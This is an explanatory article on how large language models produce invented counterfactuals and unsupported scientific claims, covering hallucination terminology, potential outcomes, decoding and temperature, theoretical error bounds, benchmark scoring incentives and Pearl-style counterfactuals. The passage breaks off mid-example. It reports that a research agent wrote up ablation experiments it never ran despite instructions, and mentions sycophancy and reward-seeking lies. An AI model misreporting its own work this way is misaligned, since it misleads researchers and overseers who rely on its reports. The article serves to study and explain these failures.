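# Invented counterfactuals and misleading scientific claims from large language models in research

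## What counts as an invented counterfactual or a misleading scientific claim

Large language models are neural networks that learn from large collections of text and generate new text in answer to a prompt. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Researchers use them to summarise literature, write code, analyse data and draft papers. Some researchers also give a model the tools to run experiments and write them up with little human help, which makes it a research agent. The text these models produce sometimes contains results that nobody obtained. Some of these results are invented comparisons, which are claims about what would have happened without a drug, or without one part of an algorithm, when nobody checked.

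A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words in numerical form. In training, it learns to rank which token most probably follows a given sequence, and in use it adds one token at a time. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) points out that ChatGPT does not always choose the top-ranked token. It can choose at random among the most likely ones, which gives its text some of the variety of human writing. The rule for choosing is called decoding. This process does not check whether an experiment took place, and the log of an experiment can affect the text only if a person or a tool has given it to the model.

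### Hallucination, and the quarrel over the word

A hallucination is fluent model output, presented as fact, that is false or has no support in the world or in the given source. The word comes from pathology and psychology, where it means perceiving something that is absent in reality, according to *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). Language researchers borrowed it for tasks like summarisation, where the output has to agree with a single source document. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the document. An extrinsic one adds something that the document neither supports nor refutes. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of each. If an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a claim in the summary that the regulator rejected it is intrinsic. The claim that "the Parisian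 Tiger" died out in 1885 is extrinsic, since no such animal ever existed.

This scheme fits poorly when people question a chatbot without giving it a document. Later surveys, including *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), therefore add a second division, between factuality (whether the output agrees with the world) and faithfulness (whether it agrees with the input, the instructions and itself). Checking factuality requires an outside reference, while checking whether an answer matches the evidence the model was supposed to use requires only that evidence, a point that *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) takes from earlier work. In research, that evidence is mostly logs and result files. If a model makes up an accuracy figure and a later run happens to produce the same one, the figure is correct but had no support when the model wrote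 it. The definition therefore needs the words "has no support" as well as "is false".

Many people dislike the term "hallucination". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses it but notes that the error differs fundamentally from human perceptual experience. Its example is a model that gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, although the prompt had asked for an answer only if the model knew it. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to a medical journal, objects that "hallucination" implies an error of perception and prefers "confabulation", the clinical word for filling a gap in memory with a false story. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, had already asked for more careful metaphors.

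"Confabulation" now has two incompatible technical definitions. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines it as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with the random seed, the number that starts off the random draws. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines a confabulation as an error that persists whatever the seed or the other sampling settings, which excludes the sotorasib error. Replacing the loose term "hallucination" with "confabulation" therefore still leaves the meaning ambiguous.

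Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, propose the word "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk without concern for truth. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, partly agrees, saying that a model can make statements without first assessing them for truth but doesn't have to if it has suitable guardrails. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) reports a reply from Gunkel and Coghlan, who point out that "bullshit" is as anthropomorphic as the words it is meant to replace and find "hallucinate" and "confabulate" more apt. Pantsar and Fabry reject all three terms. They argue that a metaphor fails when the two things it compares are too different, when there is no known way to map one onto the other, or when the familiar one is itself unclear. They prefer to speak of mistakes, which they say are usually not bugs, because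 a system that works by picking up general patterns will be wrong where the facts don't fit the pattern.

For science, the most useful complaint about the term "hallucination" is less philosophical. *Machine Mirages* (2025) objects that the term lumps together inventing a source and linking correct information to the wrong source. Those errors leave different traces in the records. The term is too well established to drop, but it doesn't distinguish between them.

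### Potential outcomes

A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened had some condition been different. Statisticians have a compact notation for it. Take a patient with an infection who receives a drug, and let $Y(1)$ be her days to recovery with the treatment and $Y(0)$ her days to recovery without it. The effect of the drug on her is

$$Y(1) - Y(0).$$

A patient took a drug and recovered in six days, so her outcome with treatment is $Y(1) = 6$. Her outcome without treatment, $Y(0)$, never happened, and no further measurement on her will reveal it. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) state this generally in *Better Think Thrice*, using the statistician Donald Rubin's framework. If $T$ is the treatment actually given (1 or 0), the observed outcome is $Y = Y(T)$, and the other outcome, $Y(1-T)$, stays unobserved.

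Every claim of an effect therefore contains a term that nobody saw for the unit in question. Research fills the hole with an observation from somewhere else, usually a control group, and the algebra shows what that substitution costs. Write $E$ for an average over patients. Then the difference between the treated and untreated groups splits into two parts:

$$E[Y \mid T{=}1] - E[Y \mid T{=}0] = \underbrace{E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T{=}1]}_{\text{effect on the treated}} + \underbrace{E[Y(0) \mid T{=}1] - E[Y(0) \mid T{=}0]}_{\text{difference that was there anyway}}$$

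Suppose doctors give a drug to the sickest patients, who recover in 6 days on average but would have needed 9 without it. Untreated patients recover in 7 days on average. The drug shortens recovery by 3 days for those who take it, but the two groups differ by only 1 day because the treated patients would otherwise have taken 2 days longer than the untreated ones. Random assignment makes that initial difference zero on average, so a randomised control group, unlike an invented one, can be used to estimate how the treated patients would have done without the drug, which nobody can observe.

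In machine learning, baselines and ablations serve the same purpose. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), a design for research agents, distinguishes the two. Its baseline comparison tests whether the full method does better than a standard one. Its ablations disable one component at a time, holding the rest constant, to measure what that component adds. A paper can have an excellent baseline comparison but no evidence about its components. The design requires exactly one ablation step per component so that any missing test is easy to notice.

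A claim can imply a comparison even when the text gives only one number. "The new module raised accuracy" compares a run with the module to a run without it. "The gain is due to the new module" implies the same comparison and makes a stronger claim about the cause.

### Three things a counterfactual can be about

Counterfactuals about the world concern, for example, whether an untreated patient would have recovered if treated. Nobody can go back and observe that outcome, so all evidence about it is indirect.

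Counterfactuals about a study concern an analysis or experiment that its authors could have run but did not, such as an ablation. Unlike a counterfactual about a patient, these can often be tested, because someone can switch the component off and train the system again on the same data. Training involves random choices, so comparing single runs is noisy, and careful authors repeat both versions with several seeds. Often the result is missing only because nobody used the computing time to get it, so there is little excuse for guessing.

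Some counterfactuals are about the language model itself. Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, describes these as statements of what a model's output would have been, or might have been, if the prompt had been $x^*$ instead of $x$. "Might" is included because the output is partly random. When a model is asked for such a statement about itself, its reply is a self-generated counterfactual explanation.

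These claims are easy to confuse. Suppose a model that grades clinical trials for quality generates the claim that it would have given one trial a higher grade if the doctors had not known who received the drug. That may be true of the model, but it is not evidence about whether the trial would have had a different result under those conditions, let alone how any patient would have fared.

A hallucinated counterfactual is a counterfactual stated as a finding with no observation, run or valid inference behind it. The phrase is descriptive, not a settled technical term. The nearest established usage, "counterfactual hallucination", has a different meaning. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, 2026) measures it in models that answer questions about pictures. For example, a model correctly accepts that a photograph shows a traditional khanjar (a dagger), then also accepts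 that it shows a hunting knife. The rate is the share of correctly accepted true statements for which the model also accepts at least one false alternative. It was 30% for Gemma-3-27B, one of the models tested in Modern Standard Arabic. These errors are wrong descriptions of what a picture shows, not claims about unobserved outcomes.

Under the definition, a counterfactual supported by valid inference is not invented. For example, an epidemiologist can use good data and stated assumptions to estimate how many people would have died without a vaccine, even though she could not observe that outcome.

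### One number with four possible histories

Suppose a paper reports 84.2% accuracy for an image classifier and 81.7% for the same classifier without one component. The reader concludes that the component adds 2.5 percentage points. Even if the first number is sound, that conclusion depends on where the second number came from.

The figure 0.817 may be a measurement, meaning that someone disabled the component, retrained the classifier, scored it on the same test images, and recorded 0.817 or a value that rounds to it in the result file for that run. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) calls such a number traceable, because a recorded result gives this value for the same experiment, metric and model as the sentence describes. A traceable number can still come from a badly designed experiment.

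If nobody has run the ablation, a sentence like "we expect accuracy to fall to about 81.7%" is a forecast. It may be well or badly founded, and a later run can settle it, but it misleads nobody because the wording makes clear that the number wasn't measured. Changing only "we expect accuracy to fall" to "accuracy fell" would present the same number as a finding and make the sentence a hallucinated counterfactual. The decimal place makes the forecast easier to mistake for a finding, because people expect that kind of precision from a measurement.

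A third possibility is misattribution, where 81.7 is in the files but belongs to something else, such as the full method's score on a different set of images or a run on another dataset. One agent-written paper that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined gave 0.1000 as the result for an encoder. The value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, and the best match was a configuration setting. In their hand-labelled sample, about four in five unsupported numbers were in the files but had been taken from the wrong place in them.

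The remaining case, and the hardest to prove, is fabrication, in which no run ever produced the number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues label a value "not found" when no available file supports it, but they do not equate this with fabrication, since an agent may have computed the value and never saved it. The evidence is stronger when the experiment itself never took place. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes several such cases in papers by its own research agent, which reported auxiliary experiments it had not run despite an explicit instruction to leave out nonexistent results. The fabricated experiments tended to appear in the ablation and analysis passages, where even human reviewers may miss them.

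In the older terminology, these cases can be either intrinsic or extrinsic hallucinations, and the difference affects how they can be checked. If the ablation was run and its log records 0.829, a reported "81.7%" is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the log, and comparing the two will expose it. If the ablation was never run, the result is extrinsic because there is no log entry to contradict. A checker that looks only for contradictions will therefore miss the invented ablation, which is the worse error.

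### Deception and overgeneralisation

None of the four histories establishes intent. In the Frankfurt passage that began the debate over "bullshit", a lie misrepresents the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them. A scientist who types 81.7 knowing that there was no run is lying. A language model may produce the same number because ablation tables usually have a score in that cell slightly lower than the full system's. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, argues that AI hallucinations arise without beliefs or communicative goals, and defines misinformation as any content contrary to the best available evidence, regardless of intent. By that definition, a number can be misinformation even if nobody knows why it is there.

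This does not rule out deception in other cases. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* sets aside cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward, which it treats as a different mechanism with similar symptoms. A wrong number alone can't show that this has happened. Stronger evidence would include that the model had access to the correct value, 0.829, and that it made the substitution only when a better-looking result earned a reward.

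In overgeneralisation, both numbers are real but the claim based on them is too broad, so tracing each number to its run would not reveal the problem. "The component improves image classification" does not follow from one dataset and one training run of each version. It may not follow even for that dataset. With 1,000 test images, and treating the two scores as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.8 to 5.8 points, which includes zero improvement. (Scoring both versions on the same images, as one should, usually narrows the interval.) The papers in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* had a related fault, in that they described findings that their figures did not show.

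## How decoding turns missing knowledge into a definite statement

A language model can complete the sentence "Without the component, accuracy fell to" even if nobody ran that ablation. The model gives every possible continuation a probability, and the decoding rule picks one. The reader sees only the chosen words, so a number that was only slightly more probable than the alternatives looks the same as one that was almost certain.

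### From probabilities to text

Write a text as a sequence of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$, with the prompt as its first part. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of each token given those before it:

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_m)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

This holds for any probability distribution over texts, so a next-token predictor can write whole documents. But Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that good prediction and good generation are different aims.

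At each position the network computes a raw score $z_i$, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the temperature $T$ enters at this step, in the form that *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) gives:

$$q_i(T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T=1$ these are the model's own probabilities. Any other temperature raises each of them to the power $1/T$ and rescales them to sum to 1. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) shows that the top token's probability approaches 1 as $T$ approaches zero, and that all tokens become equally likely as $T$ grows without limit. Greedy decoding corresponds to the limit as $T$ approaches zero and always takes $\arg\max_i q_i$.

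Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p sampling, discards the unlikely tokens before drawing one. Rank the probabilities from largest to smallest, $q_{(1)}\ge q_{(2)}\ge\dots$, and choose a threshold $\rho$, such as 0.95. The rule keeps the smallest number $k$ of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $\rho$, and rescales them:

$$k=\min\Big\{m:\sum_{i=1}^{m}q_{(i)}\ge\rho\Big\},\qquad q'_{(i)}=\frac{q_{(i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}q_{(j)}}\quad\text{for } i\le k$$

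Every other token gets probability zero.

Now take the ablation that nobody ran. Suppose the model gives three candidate numbers probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.28, and gives the true continuation, "was not run", 0.02. (The figures are illustrative. In a real model a number takes several tokens and there are many ways to admit that a run is missing, but the arithmetic works the same way at each step.)

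| Decoding rule | 81.7% | 81.2% | 80.9% | "was not run" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 34.2% | 29.6% | 28.6% | 7.6% |
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 30% | 28% | 2% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 48.7% | 27.4% | 23.8% | 0.1% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p at 0.95, temperature 1 | 40.8% | 30.6% | 28.6% | 0 |

At temperature 1, the model invents a number 98% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the four probabilities before rescaling them, which leaves the true answer, "was not run", with a probability of $0.0004/0.3288$, or about 0.1%, and raises the rate of invention to 99.9%. Greedy decoding always outputs the invented figure "81.7%". Top-p sampling never outputs "was not run", because the probabilities of the three numbers already add up to 0.98, which is past the threshold.

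A low temperature therefore makes answers more consistent, but it makes them more accurate only if the correct answer was already the most probable. If "was not run" had a probability of 0.40 and three invented numbers had 0.20 each, sampling at temperature 1 would give an invented result 60% of the time, and greedy decoding never would. A researcher who asks five times at temperature zero and gets 81.7% each time may take the agreement as confirmation, although each run only repeats the same guess.

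"Was not run" might start out much less likely than a number because papers report the experiments that people ran and seldom list the ones they skipped. Training data drawn from papers therefore contains many ablation tables full of numbers and few statements that an ablation was not run. Later training can add to this imbalance. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, warns that fine-tuning on human feedback induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A request to "report how much accuracy fell" presupposes that someone measured the fall, and a sycophantic model may accept that premise.

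### Experiments that changed the temperature

Resampling should rarely correct a false answer that has most of the probability. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested this on confident errors, drawing ten samples per question at temperatures from 0 to 1.2 and varying top-p. At temperatures up to 0.5, between 82% and 86% of the generations repeated the same false name. At 0.7, the share was still 68.4% for a Mistral model and 72.3% for a Qwen model, and the correct name appeared in fewer than 7.1% of the samples. Repetition fell at 1.0, but the text became incoherent without becoming more accurate. These percentages probably overstate how often hallucinations in general persist under resampling, because the experiment started with confident errors.

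*HalluHard* (2026), a test using multi-turn conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and code, found that temperature had a negligible effect on the hallucination rate. It also cites earlier work by Omar and colleagues in which setting the temperature to zero did not significantly reduce hallucinations. *HalluHard* left the GPT models at their default temperature because OpenAI does not let users set it, and left Gemini at 1.0 because Google warns that lower values can cause looping or worse performance.

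One result appears to point the other way. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano rewrite personal documents and counted the unsupported details. Without safeguards, the count fell from 62 at temperature 0 to 43 at 0.7 and 45 at 1.0. With safeguards, it rose from 3 to 6. Both trends are weak evidence. The averages imply only 25 outputs per setting, and the standard deviation exceeded the mean in every condition without safeguards, which is why the paper urges caution. Nearly all the fall came from one category, contamination. There were zero or one outright fabrications per setting without safeguards, and two or three with them.

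Raising the temperature makes answers more varied, but the variety may not reveal which answers are guesses. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested five settings between 0.3 and 1.2. Higher settings generally produced answers with a wider range of meanings, but did not consistently help detectors separate hallucinations from correct answers, because some of the extra variation was unrelated to hallucination. Much higher settings mostly damage the text. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) got erratic and nonsensical responses above 1.8 in a simulated consumer study. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) simulated published behavioural experiments at temperatures up to 4.0 and reports frequent hallucinations at the high end, although the share of runs that matched the original hypothesis tests stayed similar across temperatures.

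These studies measure different things, and only a few of them concern science, but none gives a reason to expect that a temperature setting will supply a fact the model lacks. *Toward Epistemic Stability* treats low temperature as a way to reduce variation between runs, not as a way to reduce hallucination.

### Why a good predictor produces false facts

If decoding only selects from the model's probabilities, it can't explain why the model assigns so much probability to false statements. Bad training data partly explains this, but Kalai and Vempala show that the problem would remain with perfect data.

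Their example is a post saying that a named woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. People write such things constantly, so a good predictor of human text should treat such sentences as likely. But if a model makes one up, it is almost certainly false, because no rule connects the woman to the sandwich and a model can only get such a fact right by having seen it.

The argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala call a text generator calibrated if the pieces of information to which it gives a certain probability occur in real text with that frequency on average. Some of the facts in future text will be absent from the training data, and a calibrated model must assign some probability to them. Because it can't distinguish true unseen statements from false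 ones, which are vastly more numerous, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

The size of this reserve can be estimated from the training data with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts in a sample occur exactly once, many others have probably not occurred yet, and the fraction seen once estimates the chance that the next fact will be new. Call this fraction $\widehat{MF}$. For $n$ training documents, under the paper's simplest assumptions, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

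$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ \widehat{MF}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\times\text{facts}}{\text{possible hallucinations}}-\frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The assumptions favor the model: every document contains at most one fact, no document contains an error, and after training all unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. If half of the lunch posts in the data describe a lunch that appears in no other post, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of the lunch posts it writes.

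*Innovation* (2026) distinguishes two consequences. The first is that some hallucination must exist once the missing facts outweigh the error terms, and the second is that its rate should roughly equal the share of missing facts. The second is harder to use for prediction. Miao and Kearns tested the relationship on actual models in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), but they reported only the qualitative pattern because the coefficients varied so much with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

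Kalai and Vempala's bound does not apply to arithmetic, because a rule determines the answer. More surprisingly, it does not apply to references to published papers either. A paper's title usually appears in many places, such as indexes and its authors' CVs, so there is no statistical need for a model to invent one. Models still produce fake references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

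### Generating is at least as hard as judging

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* derives a more general bound by comparing generation with a yes-or-no task. Divide all plausible statements into a valid set $\mathcal V$ and an error set $\mathcal E$. Build a test in which half of the items are valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training distribution $p$, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. Any language model $q$ can take this test: accept a statement $x$ if $q(x)>1/|\mathcal E|$ and reject it otherwise. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be its error rate on this "Is-It-Valid" test, and $\text{err}$ the probability that it generates an error. Then

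$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the gap between the probability of the accepted statements under $q$ and their probability under $p$.

The proof covers the two ways a model can fail the test. First, it can accept a false statement. That statement has weight $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ on the test, but the model accepts it only if its generation probability is above $1/|\mathcal E|$, at least twice that weight. Second, the model can reject valid statements. If these make up a share $b$ of real text, they have weight $b/2$ on the test. Calibration requires the model to give all the statements it rejects, valid or not, a total probability within $\delta$ of $b$. The valid ones account for at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ of that total, because each has probability $1/|\mathcal E|$ or less, and the rest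 falls on errors.

For example, suppose a model has no information about someone's date of birth and gives each of 365 dates a probability of $1/365$. That is below the threshold of $1/364$, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half the test, so the test error is $1/2$, and $\delta$ is zero. The bound implies that the model must generate a wrong date at least $1-1/364$ of the time, or 99.725%. The actual rate is $364/365$, or 99.726%.

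With many people instead of one, the facts seen once return. Let $\text{sr}$ be the fraction of $N$ training examples whose question the data answers exactly once. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ \text{sr}-\delta-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N}$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). The key step in the proof is to imagine that nature draws the answers to the unseen questions only after training has finished. The outcome has the same distribution either way, but now it is obvious that no classifier can do better than chance on them. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, one expects a model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The guarantee needs a lot of data, though. The last term is about 0.90 for ten thousand examples, which leaves almost nothing of the bound, and 0.12 for a million.

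Calibration is a reasonable requirement here because the bound describes base models, which are produced by pretraining a network to predict a large collection of text. The standard training objective penalises the model for giving low probability to the text that actually occurs. If scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down would reduce that penalty, training has not reached a minimum. The rate at which the penalty starts to change under such a rescaling is exactly $\delta$, so training that comes close to a minimum leaves $\delta$ small. Post-training, which adjusts the base model with human feedback or other rewards, can break the calibration, as it visibly did in GPT-4.

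The singleton rate sets no minimum on how often a model will invent the result of an ablation that nobody ran. The rate counts facts that appear once in the training data, and an ablation that was never run has no result to learn, unlike a birthday, which has a true value even if the training data lacks it. The theorem for prompted models also assumes that questions in use come from the same distribution as those in training, which is hardly true of a question about last night's experiment. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* predicts more errors when this assumption fails, but does not prove it.

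Kalai and Vempala briefly discuss prompts that have no factual completion, such as a list that opens by announcing the names of "The 15 Elves of San Salami". A model could stop and admit that it has no idea, but such a retraction is improbable if the training text contains none like it. They also see no clear statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about a document in its prompt, because a system could check its output against the document and filter out the mistakes. So when a research agent has the complete log in its prompt and the log contains no ablation, no theorem here implies that the agent had to invent a number.

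### Why grading rewards a guess

Post-training could in principle teach a model to leave such blanks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the usual tests work against this, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or "I don't know". For a model with confidence $c$ in its best answer, the expected score is $c$ for answering and zero for abstaining. Even guessing a birthday at random earns $1/365$ of a point on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined used this scoring.

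A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, the expected score from answering is

$$c-(1-c)L$$

This is positive exactly when $c>L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, set $t=L/(1+L)$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 require penalties of 1, 3 and 9, respectively. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2. Even with the lowest penalty, the random birthday guess has an expected score of about −0.99.

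Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, so that the right behaviour is well defined. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues call this an open rubric in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They also show that giving a fraction $t$ of a point for abstaining and nothing for an error creates the same incentive.

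Their example of the current incentive to guess comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained more and made far fewer errors. They then tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, and the system abstained if the model judged that its two answers disagreed. All four models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have turned the safeguard off.

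This establishes that the incentive exists, but finding out how much of the hallucination in today's models it explains would require comparing models trained under different scoring rules. To cover research, the proposal would also need some test questions about experiments that nobody ran. A model can assign high confidence to the claim that no result exists, but a test made up entirely of questions with known answers never rewards that answer.

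### What follows the first false number

Once "81.7%" is in the text, every later token in the product at the start of this section is conditioned on it. After "accuracy fell to 81.7%", a likely continuation is "a drop of 2.5 points, which confirms the importance of the component". The continuation "although nobody ran this experiment" is very unlikely, because writers rarely report a result and then deny that it exists. Ordinary decoding does not delete earlier tokens, so the model goes on to explain the drop in the discussion section and mention it in the abstract, and the paper is consistent throughout. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists this effect, known as snowballing, among the causes that earlier researchers proposed.

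Errors can accumulate in a long text without snowballing. If each of 100 claims had an independent 1% chance of being false, 63% of such texts would contain at least one false claim. Snowballed errors instead occur in clusters, which are more persuasive than isolated errors because the false claims are consistent with one another.

The product of next-token probabilities equals the probability of the whole text, so an ideal predictor would already account for where each token leads. Kalai and Vempala therefore reject writing one token at a time as a statistical explanation for false statements. They accept that a real network can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, so it may fail to look ahead and may begin a sentence that has no true ending.

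The order of the text can then matter. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and arrived at 1. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes the difference to models representing words as tokens rather than individual letters, so the example doesn't directly test snowballing. But it does show a model reaching the right answer by writing out the evidence before the conclusion. Similarly, if a model first lists the runs in a log, a missing run is at least apparent in the text before the model writes a sentence that might otherwise invent its result.

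### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

Several authors have concluded that language models will always hallucinate. One argument, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes to Xu and colleagues, starts from problems too hard for any computer to solve in reasonable time. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) describes a different kind of limit, for an algorithm that sees examples from an unknown language, meaning a set of valid strings, and must keep producing valid strings of its own. For some collections of languages, the algorithm can succeed only if it is allowed to keep making errors at a certain rate, and for others no allowed rate is high enough.

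A system can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise returns "I don't know". This works even when the answer is computationally hard to find, as with the contents of a securely encrypted message that nobody can decipher without the key. Kalai and Vempala likewise warn against reading their own bound as proof that hallucination is inevitable, since it applies to calibrated models and post-training can leave a model uncalibrated.

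The serious part of the objection is that the database is a poor substitute for a language model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid output or fail to cover all valid output. We should therefore not expect a system that writes freely on any subject to be free of error. This work does not settle whether such a system can recognise a particular question that it should leave unanswered.

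*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models the names of 200 bacterial species that do not exist, and told them that they could answer "NA" if a species was unknown. The models correctly answered "NA" in 66% of 11,399 queries. In 33.6%, they instead assigned the imaginary species to a category for how much is known about it. GPT-5-nano invented an answer 0.5% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 92%. A model that answered "NA" to everything would have had a perfect score on these names, so the result doesn't show how many real species a cautious model would refuse to classify. But it does show that some fluent models can abstain when there is nothing to know.

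A model also gives up no chance of being right when it declines to report a number for an ablation that was never run, because no number it could write would be a result. If it declined to guess a birthday, it would give up a small chance of being right.

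## What a valid counterfactual would require of a language model

If a system declines to guess, the researcher still has no comparison. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how a valid calculation can sometimes supply one. The calculation needs a structural causal model, which is a set of equations and noise terms for computing the effect of changing a variable. Each equation gives one variable in terms of its causes and some noise, which stands for everything the equation leaves out.

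Suppose a patient's days to recovery follow the equation

$$Y = 9 - 3T + U$$

where $T$ is 1 if she took a drug and 0 if she did not, and $U$ covers whatever else makes her faster or slower than average. She took the drug and recovered in 5 days. Pearl's method finds out how long she would have needed without it in three steps:

1. Infer the noise from what happened (abduction). Since $5 = 9 - 3 + U$, her $U$ is $-1$.
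2. Change the variable (action). Set $T$ to 0 and leave everything else alone.
3. Recompute the outcome (prediction). Without the drug she would have needed $9 - 0 - 1 = 8$ days.

The first step separates a counterfactual from a forecast. If $U$ averages zero, the forecast for a new, untreated patient is 9 days. The answer for this patient is 8, because her quick recovery is evidence about her own $U$. In Pearl's terms, the forecast concerns an intervention. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) criticizes research on language models for often blurring interventions and counterfactuals.

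Most ablations are used for forecasting. Training a classifier several times without a component, for example, shows how well such classifiers perform on average, which is usually all a paper needs. The claim "This run would have reached only 81.7% without the component" is stronger because it is about one run and its particular noise.

### Why data rarely settle the answer

The patient's 8 days came from the equation, and data alone rarely supply one. Suppose that in an enormous randomised trial half the patients survive with a drug and half survive without it. The drug may do nothing, in which case a treated patient who survived would also have survived without it. Or there may be two kinds of patient, one that the drug saves and one that it kills, in which case the treated survivor would have died without it. The trial results are identical in both cases, and enrolling more patients would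 not help, because nobody can observe the same patient with and without the drug. Statisticians call such a counterfactual non-identifiable. Beckers gives a general construction of two causal models that agree on every observed probability, but one gives a counterfactual a probability of 0 and the other gives it a probability of 1.

Other figures narrow the range. If 70% survive with the drug and 40% without it, then between 10% and 40% of patients would survive either way. A treated survivor's chance of having survived without the drug is therefore between 14% (10/70) and 57% (40/70). Getting a single number requires a further assumption. One that epidemiologists use is monotonicity, which here means that the drug never kills anyone who would have lived without it. This gives 57%, but Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*,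 describe the assumption as plausible and untestable.

A language model can complete "Without the drug, this patient would have" with "died" as easily as any other sentence. But even if the model had been trained on every published trial, those trials would not establish that this patient would have died.

A causal model isn't enough either, because its mistakes carry over into the answer. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, hid their glucose levels and diabetes status, and had an algorithm learn a treatment policy from the remaining data. About 10% of the patients died but, according to the three steps, would most likely have lived under the learned policy. In the full simulator, that policy did worse than the simulated doctors' policy. It stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low because the causal model, which left out glucose, predicted a quick discharge.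 Oberst and Sontag designed this failure to show that a doctor could catch the error by reviewing such cases individually.

### What the model would have written for another prompt

Counterfactuals about a language model's own output seem easier because people can run the model again. Given a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, the question is what the model would have written for a different prompt $x^*$. The network computes exact probabilities for any prompt. With greedy decoding there is no randomness, so running the model on $x^*$ gives the answer. If the output was sampled, however, Pearl's first step requires the noise that led to $y$, which the probabilities alone do not define.

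Take the prompt "Effect of doubling the batch size on accuracy:" and suppose that the model gives "rises" a probability of 0.6, "falls" 0.3 and "unchanged" 0.1. The changed prompt asks about the error rate instead of accuracy, and the probabilities become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. (All these figures are invented for illustration.)

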